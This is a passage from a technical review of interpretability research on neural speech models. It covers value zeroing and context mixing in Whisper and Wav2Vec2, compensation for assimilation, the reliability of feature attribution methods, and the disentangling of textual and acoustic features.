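The measures of meaning are the weakest. The text model's vectors partly reflect the letters in a word, so words that sound alike may have similar vectors even if their meanings differ. In the test with words that sound alike, speakers may pronounce the two words in a pair slightly differently. Many of the pairs were singular and plural forms of a word or present and past forms of a verb, which differ more in grammar than in meaning.

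### Traces of a forgotten language

The order in which a network learns languages may also matter. People adopted from abroad as infants often forget their first language completely, yet some later relearn its sounds unusually quickly. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues simulated this in *Lost but not erased* (August 2026) by training speech recognisers on transcribed speech in one language and then switching abruptly to another, using English, French and German.

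In the most detailed example, a network learned German for 8,400 steps and then French. Within 4,000 steps of the switch, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word had dropped to 25.9%, barely above the 25.4% it reached with scrambled input. Its accuracy in French rose to 93.6%, nearly matching the 93.7% of a network trained only on French.

Traces of German remained, mainly in layers 1 to 4 of the 12 encoder layers. RSA alone couldn't show that they were specific to German, because a network that had started with English had traces of a similar size. A relearning test gave clearer evidence. The network that had started with German needed 14.3% fewer steps to reach 70% accuracy in German than one that had learned only French, and 12.8% fewer than the one that had started with English. When the researchers swapped groups of layers between the German-then-French and French-only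 networks, swapping layers 1 to 4 reduced this advantage the most. The swaps are stronger evidence that the traces matter than a probe could provide, because they changed the networks.

This can be reconciled with the studies of tone and Dutch, where the training language mattered most in later layers, because those studies looked at the language a model had learned last. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites the upper layers, while the lower ones change less because everything above depends on them. They tested only three related languages, and only networks trained with transcripts, so it is unclear whether a self-supervised model such as Wav2Vec2 would keep similar traces.

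## How speech recognisers use context to resolve ambiguous sounds

A speech recogniser sometimes needs context to spell a word correctly because the sound alone does not determine the spelling. French speakers pronounce "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) identically, and English speakers often say "clean pan" so that it sounds like "cleam pan".

French is convenient for studying this because its spelling reflects an older pronunciation. Writing marks singular and plural on nouns, adjectives and verbs, while speech generally marks them only on determiners and pronouns. In "Elle a perdu les livres" (she lost the books), a listener can tell that there were several books only from "les", pronounced /le/, where the singular "le" would be /lə/. "Les" is the cue word and "livres" the target. The experimenter knows in advance which word the model has to rely on, so a good measure of context mixing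 should identify it. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) used such sentences to test whether measures developed for text also work on speech.

### What attention weights leave out

A transformer layer computes three vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. The weight that position i gives to position j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

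α(i, j) = softmax(q_i · k_j / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each vector, and the softmax scales the weights to be positive and add up to 1 for each position i. The layer multiplies every position's value vector by its weight and adds the results. It does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

Many studies of text models have used these weights to measure context mixing, but even a large weight adds little if j's value vector is short. As Mohebbi explains in a blog post, *value zeroing*, Goro Kobayashi and colleagues showed in 2020 that this often happens with frequent words that carry little information. They proposed measuring the length of the weighted value vector instead, a score known as the attention norm.

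After the attention step, a residual connection adds the position's previous vector back in, and a feed-forward network, which holds most of the layer's parameters, transforms the sum. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), Kobayashi's group found that the share coming from other positions was considerably below half, whereas earlier work had assumed that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. Mohebbi and his co-authors argue in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* that this calculation understates context mixing, because the vector carried by the residual connection already contains context from the layers below.

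### Value zeroing

Their own measure takes the whole layer into account:

1. Run the sentence through the layer and record the output for the target position i, called x_i.
2. Set the value vector of one context position j to zero in every attention head. Leave the queries and keys as they were, so that the attention weights do not change.
3. Recompute the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward network, and record the new output for position i.
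4. Calculate the cosine distance between the two outputs.
5. Repeat this for every position j and scale the scores so that they add up to 1.

The score before scaling is

C(i, j) = 1 − cosine(x_i, x_i without the value of j)

The formula resembles the omission score, but deleting a word changes the queries and keys of the remaining words, so the network redistributes its attention among them. Value zeroing keeps the attention weights fixed and removes only what position j contributes through them.

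In an invented example with two activations, "livres" gives an attention weight of 0.8 to "perdu", whose value vector is (0.5, 0), and 0.2 to "les", whose value vector is (0, 20). The weighted vectors are (0.4, 0) and (0, 4). If the residual connection adds (2.6, 0) and we ignore the feed-forward network, the output is (3, 4). Without "perdu" it would be (2.6, 4), at a cosine distance of only about 0.002 from the original output, while without "les" it would be (3, 0), at a distance of 0.40. Nearly all the influence therefore comes from "les", even though "perdu" has four times the attention weight.

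The researchers first tested the method on BERT, with English sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", in which "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". They hid the verb and measured how much the model drew on the cue word at that position. Raw attention identified the cue less well than random scores. The table compares three measures in a version of BERT fine-tuned for this task. The middle column gives the correlation, across layers, between the cue's score and how well a probe could detect singular or plural at the hidden position. The last column gives the correlation between a word's score, combined over all layers, and the model's loss of confidence when the researchers blanked out that word.

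| Measure | Agreement with the probe | Agreement with blanking out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Attention norm | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Value zeroing | 0.64 | 0.31 |

Value zeroing did best on both tests, but 0.31 is a weak correlation, and the other figure comes from a network with only 12 layers. The method is better than the alternatives on these tests but could still be inaccurate. Blanking out words is also an imperfect standard because it makes the input unnatural.

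### From frames to words

In the French recordings, the average word lasted 369 milliseconds and covered 19 frames, so the method needed adapting. Mohebbi and his colleagues located the words with the Montreal Forced Aligner, then converted their start and end times into frame numbers:

frame = t / (total duration) × (number of frames), rounded up

Whisper always pads its input to 30 seconds, which gives 1,500 frames. A word that lasts from 1.00 to 1.37 seconds therefore runs from frame 50 to frame 69.

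To score the contribution of word j to word i, they set the value vectors in all of word j's frames to zero at once. They then averaged the resulting change over the frames of word i:

S(i ← j) = (1 / |I|) × Σ [1 − cosine(x_n, x_n without word j)], summed over the frames n in I

I is the set of frames in word i, and |I| is the number of those frames. The other two measures are averages over all pairs of frames in the two words and over all attention heads.

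These scores are harder to interpret than the ones for text for two reasons. First, zeroing 30 frames removes more than zeroing five, which favours long words. French determiners and pronouns are short, so this probably lowers the cue's score. Second, after several layers, the frames next to "les" may also contain traces of it, which remain when only the frames of "les" are zeroed. A low score in a higher layer therefore does not prove that the target has no access to the cue.

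### The sentences and the recognisers

The sentences came from the French test set of Common Voice, a public collection of recordings with 26 hours of speech in this part. The researchers used a parser to find three patterns and excluded words whose singular and plural sound different, such as "œil" and "yeux" (eye and eyes). They kept only sentences in which every model had transcribed both the cue and the target correctly. That left 1,000:

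- 720 with a determiner and a noun, such as "une vie" (a life)
- 257 with a pronoun and a verb, such as "on y trouve" (one finds there)
- 23 with a noun phrase and a verb, such as "les enfants se révoltent" (the children rebel)

Some cues are less clear than "les livres". "Il" (he) and "ils" (they) sound the same unless the next word starts with a vowel, so the cue may be ambiguous to the ear in some of the pronoun sentences. In one published example, "le club et Alexander se séparent" (the club and Alexander part ways), the marked cue is "le club", although the verb is plural because of "et Alexander". Only 23 sentences have that pattern, so such errors can hardly have affected the averages, but ambiguous pronouns could have, because pronoun sentences make up a quarter of the data.

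The study compared encoder-only models with encoder-decoder models. The encoder-only models, XLSR-53 and XLSR-1, belong to the Wav2Vec2 family and have 24 layers. Developers trained XLSR-53 on 56,000 hours of speech in 53 languages and XLSR-1 on 7,000 hours of French, then fine-tuned both for French speech recognition. These models assign a letter or a blank to each frame, and a simple procedure merges the repeats into words. The encoder-decoder models were the base, small and medium versions of Whisper, with 6, 12 and 24 encoder layers. Each layer of Whisper's decoder can use the encoder's output (cross-attention) and the text generated so far (self-attention).

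The encoder-only model chooses the letters for "livres" from the activations in its last layer, and no decoder can correct them afterwards. Whisper, by contrast, could resolve the ambiguity in either its encoder or its decoder. Since the encoder-only model transcribed all 1,000 targets correctly, its last layer must normally have contained the information that they were singular or plural. It was not yet known in which layers that information appears.

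### Where the cue enters

In XLSR-53, the cue word's share of the score was highest in the middle layers, notably layers 10, 12 and 15. With random weights, the share was low and about the same in every layer. XLSR-1 showed the same general pattern.

In the encoder of Whisper medium, the cue's share was hardly higher than in the untrained network, except for slight increases in layers 19 to 21 and 23 to 24. The decoder drew on the cue much more, mainly through self-attention. In the sentence "On y trouve un aéroport" (there is an airport there), for example, the decoder's representation of "trouve" in layer 10 relied notably on the written word "on". Mohebbi and colleagues suggest that the decoder uses the written cue because it is easier to use than the sound. That makes sense, since "les" is a single token in the text but a short stretch of frames in the audio.

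Value zeroing and the attention norm largely agreed, while raw attention was nearly uniform and showed little. Attention weights can still be useful for other purposes. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) compares the decoder's cross-attention with scores for how relevant each encoder state was to each output word. Averaged over the decoder's layers, the attention weights were among the best available indicators of this relevance, but captured only 52 to 75% of it.

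As a check, the researchers trained a probe to tell from the target word's activations whether the word was singular or plural. In the XLSR models, accuracy jumped in the middle layers, notably layer 10, where the cue's score was also high. In Whisper's encoders, accuracy rose gradually, with a jump at layer 20 in the medium version, which also matched the cue's scores. The probe reached almost 100% on Whisper's decoders, but it did so even when their weights were random. It could simply recognise the written word, which has an "s" in the plural, so this result is not strong evidence that the decoder handles agreement.

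The probe also shows that Whisper's encoder captures some information about grammatical number. The gap between encoder and decoder is smaller in larger versions of Whisper, so the encoder of an even larger version might do more of the disambiguation.

### Silencing the cue

The researchers also tested what the output depends on by changing the input and measuring how much the model's confidence in the correct target word fell. They silenced the cue in the recording, replaced its token in Whisper's written text with an unknown token, or did both. As a control, they silenced the target.

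Silencing the cue in the recording greatly reduced the confidence of the encoder-only models but had little effect on Whisper as long as the written cue was still there. Blanking out the written cue sharply reduced Whisper's confidence, by about the same amount whether or not the audio cue was also silenced. Whisper therefore seems to tell that "livres" is plural from the "les" it has just written. It needs the sound of "les" to write that word, so the audio still matters indirectly.

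This is causal evidence, but only at the level of the input. The researchers did not silence or blank out any other word for comparison, and an unknown token in the middle of a sentence may reduce a decoder's confidence whichever word it replaces. They also measured confidence only in "livres", whereas their earlier BERT study compared the correct form with its competitor, which separates uncertainty about singular or plural from uncertainty about the word itself. In the speech study, a fall in confidence could mean that the model had become more likely to output either "lettres", a different word, or "livre", the singular.

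Mohebbi and colleagues point out that each French target has a single cue, whereas other ambiguities may involve several cues that can agree or conflict. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024), a follow-up from Tilburg, applies value zeroing to sentences with more than one cue word, but in text models. In *Quantifying Context-Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2025), Mohebbi turned the word-level method for speech into a public notebook for the Rotterdam tutorial.

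### Context in Whisper's encoder

Experiments in *Beyond Transcription* (2025) show that encoders in models like Whisper also use context, although the French results could suggest that they process sound and leave context to the decoder. The experiments used recordings in which the speaker says something unexpected, such as "white lice", but the recogniser writes the expected "white rice". There were 153 such cases for Whisper and 251 for Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts audio. The researchers intervened on individual components of each network and checked whether the model then wrote the word the speaker had said.

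| Intervention | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| In the encoder | 130 of 153 (85.0%) | 171 of 251 (68.1%) |
| In the decoder | 126 of 153 (82.4%) | 147 of 251 (58.6%) |

The encoder must already favour the expected word in many cases, because changing it should not have helped so often if the decoder alone had turned "lice" into "rice".

The two studies are compatible. "Lice" and "rice" differ in sound, so an encoder that has learned which words go together can move its representation of the sound towards the more likely one. "Livre" and "livres" are pronounced the same and differ only in spelling, which Whisper's decoder produces. The French finding is therefore best read as a claim about silent grammatical endings rather than context in general.

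### Hearing "clean" in "cleam pan"

In the French case the sound fits both spellings equally well, but in place assimilation it suggests the wrong one. English speakers make an /n/ with the tongue behind the upper teeth and a /p/ with the lips. In "clean pan", the lips often close early, so the /n/ sounds close to an /m/. Listeners usually hear "clean" anyway, which researchers call compensation for assimilation.

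Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of phonological assimilation by neural speech recognition models*, studied how Wav2Vec2 handles such sounds when transcribing speech. Several kinds of context could help it recognise "cleam pan" as "clean pan": the following /p/ explains why an /n/ might sound like an /m/, "cleam" is not an English word, and "clean pan" is a likely phrase in a sentence about washing up.

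They began with a behavioural test, giving the model recordings like those psychologists use in listening experiments with people and examining how different cues in the context affected its transcriptions. The /n/ in "clean" can turn into an /m/ before a lip sound, as in "cleam pan", but "cleam spoon" has no lip sound right after the /m/ to explain the change. A model that has learned this English pattern should therefore be more likely to write "clean" before "pan" than before "spoon", whereas one that relies only on "cleam" not being a word should write "clean" in both.

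Wav2Vec2 compensated for the assimilation, and probes showed where in the network this happens. In most layers, the activations for the assimilated sound corresponded to the /m/ the speaker had produced. They shifted to the intended /n/ only in the final layers.

This is later than in the French study, where number information reached the target in the middle of the encoder. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and training. One plausible reason for the difference is that the sound of "livres" doesn't conflict with the plural, so the network can add that information at any point. For "cleam pan", the network has to override the acoustic evidence, which may help only near the output, where fine-tuning rewards the correct letter.

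Pouw and colleagues used causal interventions to test which cue causes the shift. The results suggest that the model relies on minimal phonological cues in the context and may not need to identify the words or the topic of the sentence. Earlier simulations with older kinds of speech recognisers had suggested the same. The recognisers that best matched human listeners used information about how neighbouring sounds affect one another and which sequences of sounds are common, but did not use a vocabulary or word boundaries.

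The assimilation study adds a causal step to the French one. Value zeroing changes something inside the network, but its score measures the change in another activation of the same layer, not in the transcript. A high score for "les" in layer 10 shows that information from the word reached the target's frames, though not necessarily information about its grammatical number. The French study partly addressed this limitation by silencing the cue. In the assimilation study, Pouw and colleagues went further by asking which properties of the context produce the correct interpretation. However, their result comes from a single model, while the French result holds for two designs and five networks.

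Results from both the behavioural test and the probes are harder to interpret for assimilation than for homophones, because assimilation is often incomplete. The "m" in "cleam pan" may still contain traces of an /n/, so a network that writes "clean" has not necessarily used the /p/. In the older simulations, some recognisers recovered the intended sound even without the following context that would explain the change. They must have used such traces, which human listeners apparently do not use.

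The same question arises with sounds that speakers leave out. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) examines African American English, in which speakers may drop the last consonant of a word like "test". The study used 6,760 words from recorded speech. Probes on the base version of Wav2Vec2 and on Whisper small typically distinguished reduced from full pronunciations with 70 to 80% accuracy, yet the activations for the two remained close together. The study concludes that the models treat the reduced form as a regular variant of the full one. But the activations could also be close because the speakers weakened the consonant without dropping it completely, or because the rest of the word is the same. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (2026) extends the research on compensation to pitch. There too,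 separating the effect of context from traces in the signal requires changing the neighbouring sounds while keeping the ambiguous one unchanged.

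## Finding which parts of the audio drive a decision

In the French sentences, the researchers knew in advance which word should determine the spelling, so they could silence it and see what happened. Usually, researchers don't know which part of a recording matters. If a network labels a recording as angry, the reason might be one shouted word, the tone of the whole sentence or a slammed door in the background. To find out, researchers use feature attribution methods, which score each part of the input by how much it contributed to a particular output.

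### Gradients and perturbations

Perturbation-based methods change part of the input and measure the effect on the output. Gradient-based methods calculate how fast the output changes with each input number. *Interpreto* (2025), a paper on a software library for explaining transformers, points out that the two are closely related, since a gradient is the limit of ever smaller perturbations. Gradients take only one or a few passes through the network, but they can be unstable and sensitive to noise. Perturbation is slower but works with any model.

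Four standard methods are relevant here:

- Saliency uses the gradient at the actual recording.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a neutral input such as silence and moves towards the recording in small steps. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the total change in the input.
- Feature Ablation removes one part of the input at a time and records how much the output changes.
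- LIME removes many random combinations of parts, then fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which parts were present. Each part's weight in the regression is its score.

For Integrated Gradients, the score of input number i is

IG(i) = (x_i − b_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line from b to x

where x is the recording, b the neutral input and f the output being explained.

Suppose a network's confidence that a command is about lights depends only on the volume of the word "lights". Confidence rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the volume goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. At the full volume of 1, the gradient is 0, so Saliency scores the word 0. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient from silence to full volume, which is 2 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it scores the word 1. Feature Ablation also scores it 1, because confidence drops from 1 to 0 without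 the word. But if the speaker had said "lights" twice, removing either one might change nothing, in which case Feature Ablation would score both 0.

### Choices that audio forces

A sentence has a few dozen tokens at most, so it is easy to compute and read one score per token, as with the omission scores for captions. With audio, researchers first have to decide how to divide the recording into parts.

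Wav2Vec2 takes the raw waveform as input, and the individual numbers in a waveform mean nothing to a listener. A spectrogram, which shows the energy at each frequency over time, is easier to interpret. Researchers can get scores for a spectrogram from Wav2Vec2 by putting a fixed conversion from spectrogram to waveform in front of the network. They can also compute scores for the frames that the network's initial convolutional layers produce.

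The length of the parts can also change the results a lot. Gradient methods score every input number, and researchers then combine the scores into frames or words. With perturbation, they can instead remove a whole word at once. If the network can fill in any missing 10 milliseconds from the surrounding sound, the scores for the short pieces of a word will each be close to zero, and so will their sum, even if removing the whole word would change the decision.

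Scores can also be positive or negative. Adding +5 and −5 gives 0, while adding their absolute values gives 10, so the method of combining scores can affect whether a word looks important. Unlike averages, sums favour long words.

Finally, something has to replace the removed sound. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, tested three options on 1,100 clips of sounds such as speech, rain and bagpipes. They replaced the spectrogram with zeros, each frequency's average energy, or random noise of similar strength. Their classifiers were AST, a transformer, and two versions of PANNs, a convolutional network. AST and one version of PANNs had been trained on spectrograms with parts blanked out (masked training). The table shows each classifier's most common top label when the whole clip was replaced.

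| Replacement | AST | PANNs, ordinary training | PANNs, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Silence | Silence | Music |
| Average energy | Mains hum | Buzzer | Sine wave |
| Noise | White noise | White noise | Static |

None of the replacements is neutral, because the classifier responds to each as a sound of some kind. García-Peguinho and colleagues then replaced only part of each clip. They treated the classifier's 527 output scores as a point in space and drew a line from the output for the fully replaced clip to the output for the original. If restoring the sound only restored the original output, partly replaced clips would fall on this line. For example, if the line runs from (0, 0) to (10, 0) and a partly replaced clip gives (4, 3), the output has moved a distance of 5 from the start and lies 3 away from the line, which is 60% of the distance moved. This percentage averaged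 between 41% and 77%, depending on the classifier and the replacement. LIME and similar methods follow the score of a single label, so they miss these shifts away from the line.

Some of the shift would occur without any distortion. In a clip with a dog and a person talking, hiding the bark should lower the score for "dog" and leave "speech" alone, which moves the output off the line. But the main direction of the shift also depended on which replacement the researchers used, so some of the shift comes from the replacement. All three classifiers were built for general sounds, and the effect may be larger or smaller in speech models.

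### Nine copies of the same model

*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Tilburg and Groningen, tests how these choices affect reliability. A reliable measurement gives the same answer when repeated under similar conditions. A valid one measures what it is supposed to, here the parts of the audio that the model uses. A method that always picked the first word would be reliable but not valid. An unreliable method can't be valid, so the researchers started with reliability.

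They fine-tuned the base version of Wav2Vec2 on three tasks:

- recognising whether a speaker had described themselves as male or female
- recognising which of 40 people was speaking
- recognising the intent of a spoken command, with separate labels for the action, the object and the location, as in "turn on the lights in the kitchen"

The first two tasks used 12,040 recordings from Common Voice, 301 per speaker, and the third used the Fluent Speech Commands dataset. For each task, the researchers trained nine copies of the model that differed only in their random seed. They left the convolutional layers unchanged so that the transformer layers of all nine copies received identical input.

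The copies behaved almost identically. They were 99.0% accurate on the speaker task and at least 99.7% accurate on the others. On the few recordings that at least one copy got wrong, their agreement was moderate, between 0.36 and 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Shen and colleagues assumed that copies this similar rely on similar parts of a recording, so a reliable method should give them similar scores.

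Their measure, inter-seed agreement (ISA), takes the highest-scoring 20% of the input for two copies, A and B, and calculates how much of it they share:

ISA = average over recordings of (number of parts in both top 20% sets) / (number of parts in one set)

If a recording has ten parts and copy A ranks parts 3 and 7 highest while copy B ranks parts 3 and 8 highest, they share one of their top two parts, so the score is 0.5. Random rankings would score about 0.2. Nine copies make 36 pairs, and the study reports the median score over these pairs.

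The researchers tested all four methods on waveforms, spectrograms and the output of the convolutional layers, using silence as the neutral input. For the waveform, Feature Ablation and LIME removed 10 milliseconds at a time because shorter segments would have taken too much computing.

Agreement was low to moderate, below 0.6 for most combinations. Integrated Gradients usually had the highest agreement, but it didn't exceed 0.5 for most tasks. Its highest median was about 0.7, for recognising gender from the output of the convolutional layers, but agreement varied widely between pairs of copies. LIME was barely better than random scores in most cases. This may be partly because LIME has to estimate 300 weights for a three-second recording, one for each 10-millisecond piece, from a limited number of random combinations of pieces. The choice of method generally affected agreement more than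 the choice of input.

Combining the scores into frames or words didn't help, and agreement on intent stayed below 0.6 with every method. This surprised the researchers, since averaging should smooth out random differences and the intent of a command should depend on particular words. They kept the positive and negative signs when combining scores, so the scores may have cancelled out, leaving word scores that were mostly noise.

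### Why silencing whole words worked

The exception was a test in which Shen and colleagues located the words with forced alignment and used Feature Ablation and LIME to remove whole words. Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2024) had taken a similar approach in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*. With whole words removed, agreement on the three intent labels was much higher than before, and the form of the input mattered less. For gender and speakers, no combination of method and input was consistently reliable.

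The likely explanation is that a command's intent depends on one or two words. Removing "lights" takes away all the evidence for the object and changes the output far more than random differences between copies would, while removing "the" changes almost nothing, so the copies tend to agree on which words matter. In contrast, 10 milliseconds of sound closely resembles the next 10, so removing it has a tiny effect that random differences can easily hide. Location was less reliable than action or object, perhaps because other words in a command also indicate it.

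A voice is audible in every word, so a network can recognise a speaker from almost any part of a recording. Two copies may therefore really rely on different parts, and a low ISA would then be correct rather than a failure of the method. The measure can't distinguish between these cases for speakers and gender, but it more or less can for intent, because the researchers applied both procedures to the same nine copies. If the copies agree about which words matter when the words are silenced, their disagreement in the combined scores must come mostly from the scoring.

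The word-level scores are also coarse. In a five-word command, the top 20% is a single word, so ISA only measures how often two copies have the same most important word. Shen and colleagues conclude that standard methods work when a speech task resembles a text task, and that other speech tasks may need methods designed for speech. They suggest scoring frequencies, loudness or pitch as well as moments in time.

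### Attribution in speech recognition

Speech recognition offers a way to check whether an explanation is valid, because a phoneme in the output should depend mainly on the sound at that moment. *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (Wu, Bell and Rajan, 2023), a study from Edinburgh, used this to test LIME on a phoneme recogniser. The audio was the same sentence read by all 630 speakers in TIMIT, where linguists had marked the start and end of each phoneme. Using these hand-marked segments, LIME ranked the right one among the top three for 62% of phonemes. This rose to 76% when the researchers removed only segments that lay close together, and to 96% with equal 70-millisecond slices instead of the hand-marked segments, compared with about 12% for a random ranking.

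The last improvement is partly an artefact, because nearly 40% of the phonemes overlapped with more than one slice, usually two, and finding any of them counted as correct. Still, LIME was far better here than in the Tilburg study. The parts of the audio it used were several times longer than 10 milliseconds, and the decision it had to explain was local. That fits the explanation for the word-level exception, and suggests that the unit doesn't have to be a word as long as it is about the size of what the decision depends on. LIME may also be a weak choice for speech. In *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023), two other perturbation methods gave smaller and more consistent explanations.

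*SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024), a study from Trento, got good results without using words or phonemes. Its method groups neighbouring points of a spectrogram with similar energy into patches. It then sets random patches to the average energy 20,000 times and measures how much the model's probabilities for the next token change. To test the resulting scores, the team removed the highest-scoring parts of the spectrogram in steps of 5% and tracked a speech recogniser's word error rate, which should rise quickly if the scores are right. The table gives the area under the error curve (higher is better) and an index of how much of the spectrogram the explanation highlights (lower is better).

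| Method | Errors after removal | Size of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that follow the sound | 92.5 | 29.7 |
| Patches on a fixed grid | 90.7 | 33.3 |
| Single points | 71.4 | 47.9 |

Most of the gain came from removing groups of points rather than single ones. The shape of the patches mattered much less, which again suggests that the gain depends mainly on the size of the unit removed.

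García-Peguinho and colleagues warn that removal tests favour methods that replace removed audio in the same way as the test. This could have helped the patches against Bubble Noise, another method in the comparison, which covers sounds with white noise and scored 65.0. It is less likely to explain the patches' advantage over single points, if the researchers blanked those out in the same way.

The patches also gave plausible results for individual sounds. For "so", the recogniser's scores were high above 4,000 hertz, where /s/ has most of its energy, and for "no" they peaked around 300 hertz, where /n/ does. A follow-up paper, *Echoes of Phonetics* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025), made this comparison systematically for vowels, plosives and fricatives.

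Such scores cover everything that contributes to a word, not just what made the model choose it over another. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) extends the patch method to measure how much each patch changes the probability of the chosen word relative to an alternative. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) applies this to speech translation, where English "tired" may become masculine "stanco" or feminine "stanca" in Italian. Hiding between 1% and 20% of the spectrogram, starting with the highest-scoring parts, switched the gender of the translated word in 37 to 47% of examples. The high-scoring sounds therefore affect the choice, though hiding them usually wasn't enough to reverse it.

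This result for gender is more encouraging than the Tilburg one, but the two studies tested different things. A method can find sounds that influence a model's choice even if another copy of the model would have relied on different sounds.

Reliability has had less attention. *Listening with Attention* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to it on the large version of Whisper, by adding mild noise to a recording or shifting it slightly in time and comparing the explanations before and after. LIME was the least stable at 0.60, followed by SHAP, another perturbation method, at 0.62, Integrated Gradients at 0.63 and removing continuous stretches of sound at 0.65. The paper's own method, which combines attention weights with gradients and gives more weight to sharply focused attention heads, reached 0.78. All the scores were rescaled, so they can't be compared with ISA.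 LIME came last in both studies, but Integrated Gradients, which came first in the other study, was third here.

For many other tasks, validity is hard to test. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) notes that most audio tasks have no clear correct explanation to compare with.

### Separating the words from the voice

Even a perfect score for each moment of audio doesn't show what about that moment mattered. If "happy" gets a high score from a network that recognises emotions, the reason could be the word or how the person said it. In *Disentangling Textual and Acoustic Features of Neural Speech Representations* (2024), a collaboration between Tilburg, Amsterdam and Edinburgh, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues tried to separate the two by splitting a speech model's activations into a textual part and an acoustic part.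 The textual part contains what is needed to write down the words, and the acoustic part contains whatever else in the sound helps with a given task. They later revised the paper with further experiments and retitled it *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders*.

The method relies on an information bottleneck. A small network, the bottleneck encoder, turns each frame's activations h into a much shorter vector z, typically with 128 numbers. Training minimises

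loss = prediction error + β × information cost

The prediction error pushes z to keep whatever helps with the task, while the information penalty pushes it to discard everything else. β sets the balance between them.

To make information costly, the encoder doesn't output z directly. For each number in z, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training draws the number at random from that bell curve. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the curve is from a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

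cost per number = ½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the penalty is 0, but the number is noise and carries no information about the audio. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the number is precise and depends on the input, but the penalty is about 3.8. The encoder therefore does best to keep a number informative only if this reduces the prediction error enough to offset the penalty.

Mohebbi and colleagues trained two such encoders, leaving the speech model itself unchanged:

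1. The textual encoder learns to predict the transcript, letter by letter, from about 17 hours of transcribed speech. Speakers and pitch don't help with spelling, so keeping them only adds cost.
2. The acoustic encoder learns to predict the emotion or the speaker. The classifier also receives the finished textual vectors. Since the words are already available there, repeating them in the acoustic vector would add cost without reducing the error.

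During training, β rises gradually from 0.1 to 1. In the revised version, fixing β at 0.1 or 0.3 left the two parts overlapping, while fixing it at 0.5 or more prevented the encoders from learning properly. Training both encoders at once also worked worse. With the base Wav2Vec2, before fine-tuning for speech recognition, training them together made transcription fail completely, whether the other task was recognizing emotions or identifying speakers.

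### Are the parts really separate?

Mohebbi and colleagues checked the split by training probes on each part. The table shows the revised version's results for the base Wav2Vec2, with and without the information penalty. The first column is a word error rate, where 100% means total failure, and the others are percentage accuracies. The acoustic part appears to be the one for emotion.

| Input to the probe | Word errors | Loudness | Pitch | Gender | Speaker |
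|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 61 | 63 | 79 | 100 | 100 |
| Textual part | 48 | 25 | 27 | 55 | 7 |
| Acoustic part | 100 | 39 | 44 | 77 | 40 |
| Textual part, no cost | 34 | 39 | 65 | 91 | 90 |
| Acoustic part, no cost | 100 | 37 | 44 | 73 | 37 |
| Guessing | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 4 |

The textual part is better for transcription than the original activations, but a probe can hardly identify the speaker from it. The information penalty removes the speaker's identity, since without the penalty the probe identifies the speaker 90% of the time.

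The penalty seems to make little difference to the acoustic part. Probes couldn't transcribe it in either case, probably because an encoder needs little information about letters to recognise emotions. Word error rate is also a coarse measure, since a probe could recognise many individual sounds and still get every word wrong, so the acoustic part may contain some phonetic information that this test doesn't detect.

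"Textual" also has a narrow meaning here, covering whatever predicts the letters, which could be little more than the phonemes. The researchers removed punctuation from the transcripts, so intonation that turns a statement into a question doesn't appear in them and can only end up in the acoustic part.

Classifiers could still recognise emotions and speakers from the compressed vectors. On 4,064 recordings of acted conversations labelled angry, happy, neutral or sad, their accuracy was 57 to 66%, depending on the speech model, compared with 55 to 64% from the original activations and 25% from guessing. They identified the right speaker out of 24 from Common Voice at least 97.9% of the time. On 40 speakers from another collection, VoxCeleb, compression raised accuracy from 70% to 87% with HuBERT but only from 57% to 58% with Wav2Vec2.

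In the large models, the acoustic part for speaker recognition contained more information about pitch, loudness and identity than the acoustic part for emotion. A probe identified the speaker 26% of the time from Wav2Vec2's emotion vectors, compared with 98% from the original activations. Mohebbi and colleagues suggest that such vectors could help protect privacy, but 26% is still more than six times chance.

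### Emotion and speakers by layer

The researchers trained new encoders on one layer at a time to see where each kind of information is available. Emotion was easiest to recognise from the middle layers. Transcription improved towards the last layers in HuBERT, but in Wav2Vec2 it was best in the middle and failed in the last layers. Fine-tuning Wav2Vec2 for speech recognition made its last layers good for transcription and much worse for emotion recognition.

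Probing the two parts separately shows that, in the last layers of the fine-tuned model, the acoustic part contributed much less to recognising emotion and the textual part contributed more. A model that recognises "terrible" more reliably can use the word's meaning even as it loses information about tone of voice. HuBERT's acoustic part contributed more than Wav2Vec2's in the middle layers, and its textual part contributed more in the last layer.

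The study didn't repeat this analysis for speakers. But encoders that could combine all the layers learned how much weight to give each one. In base models, the encoders for speakers and emotion relied more on the early layers, while in large models they used all layers about equally. The encoders for transcription relied on the upper middle layers or, after fine-tuning, on the last layer.

### Two scores for each moment

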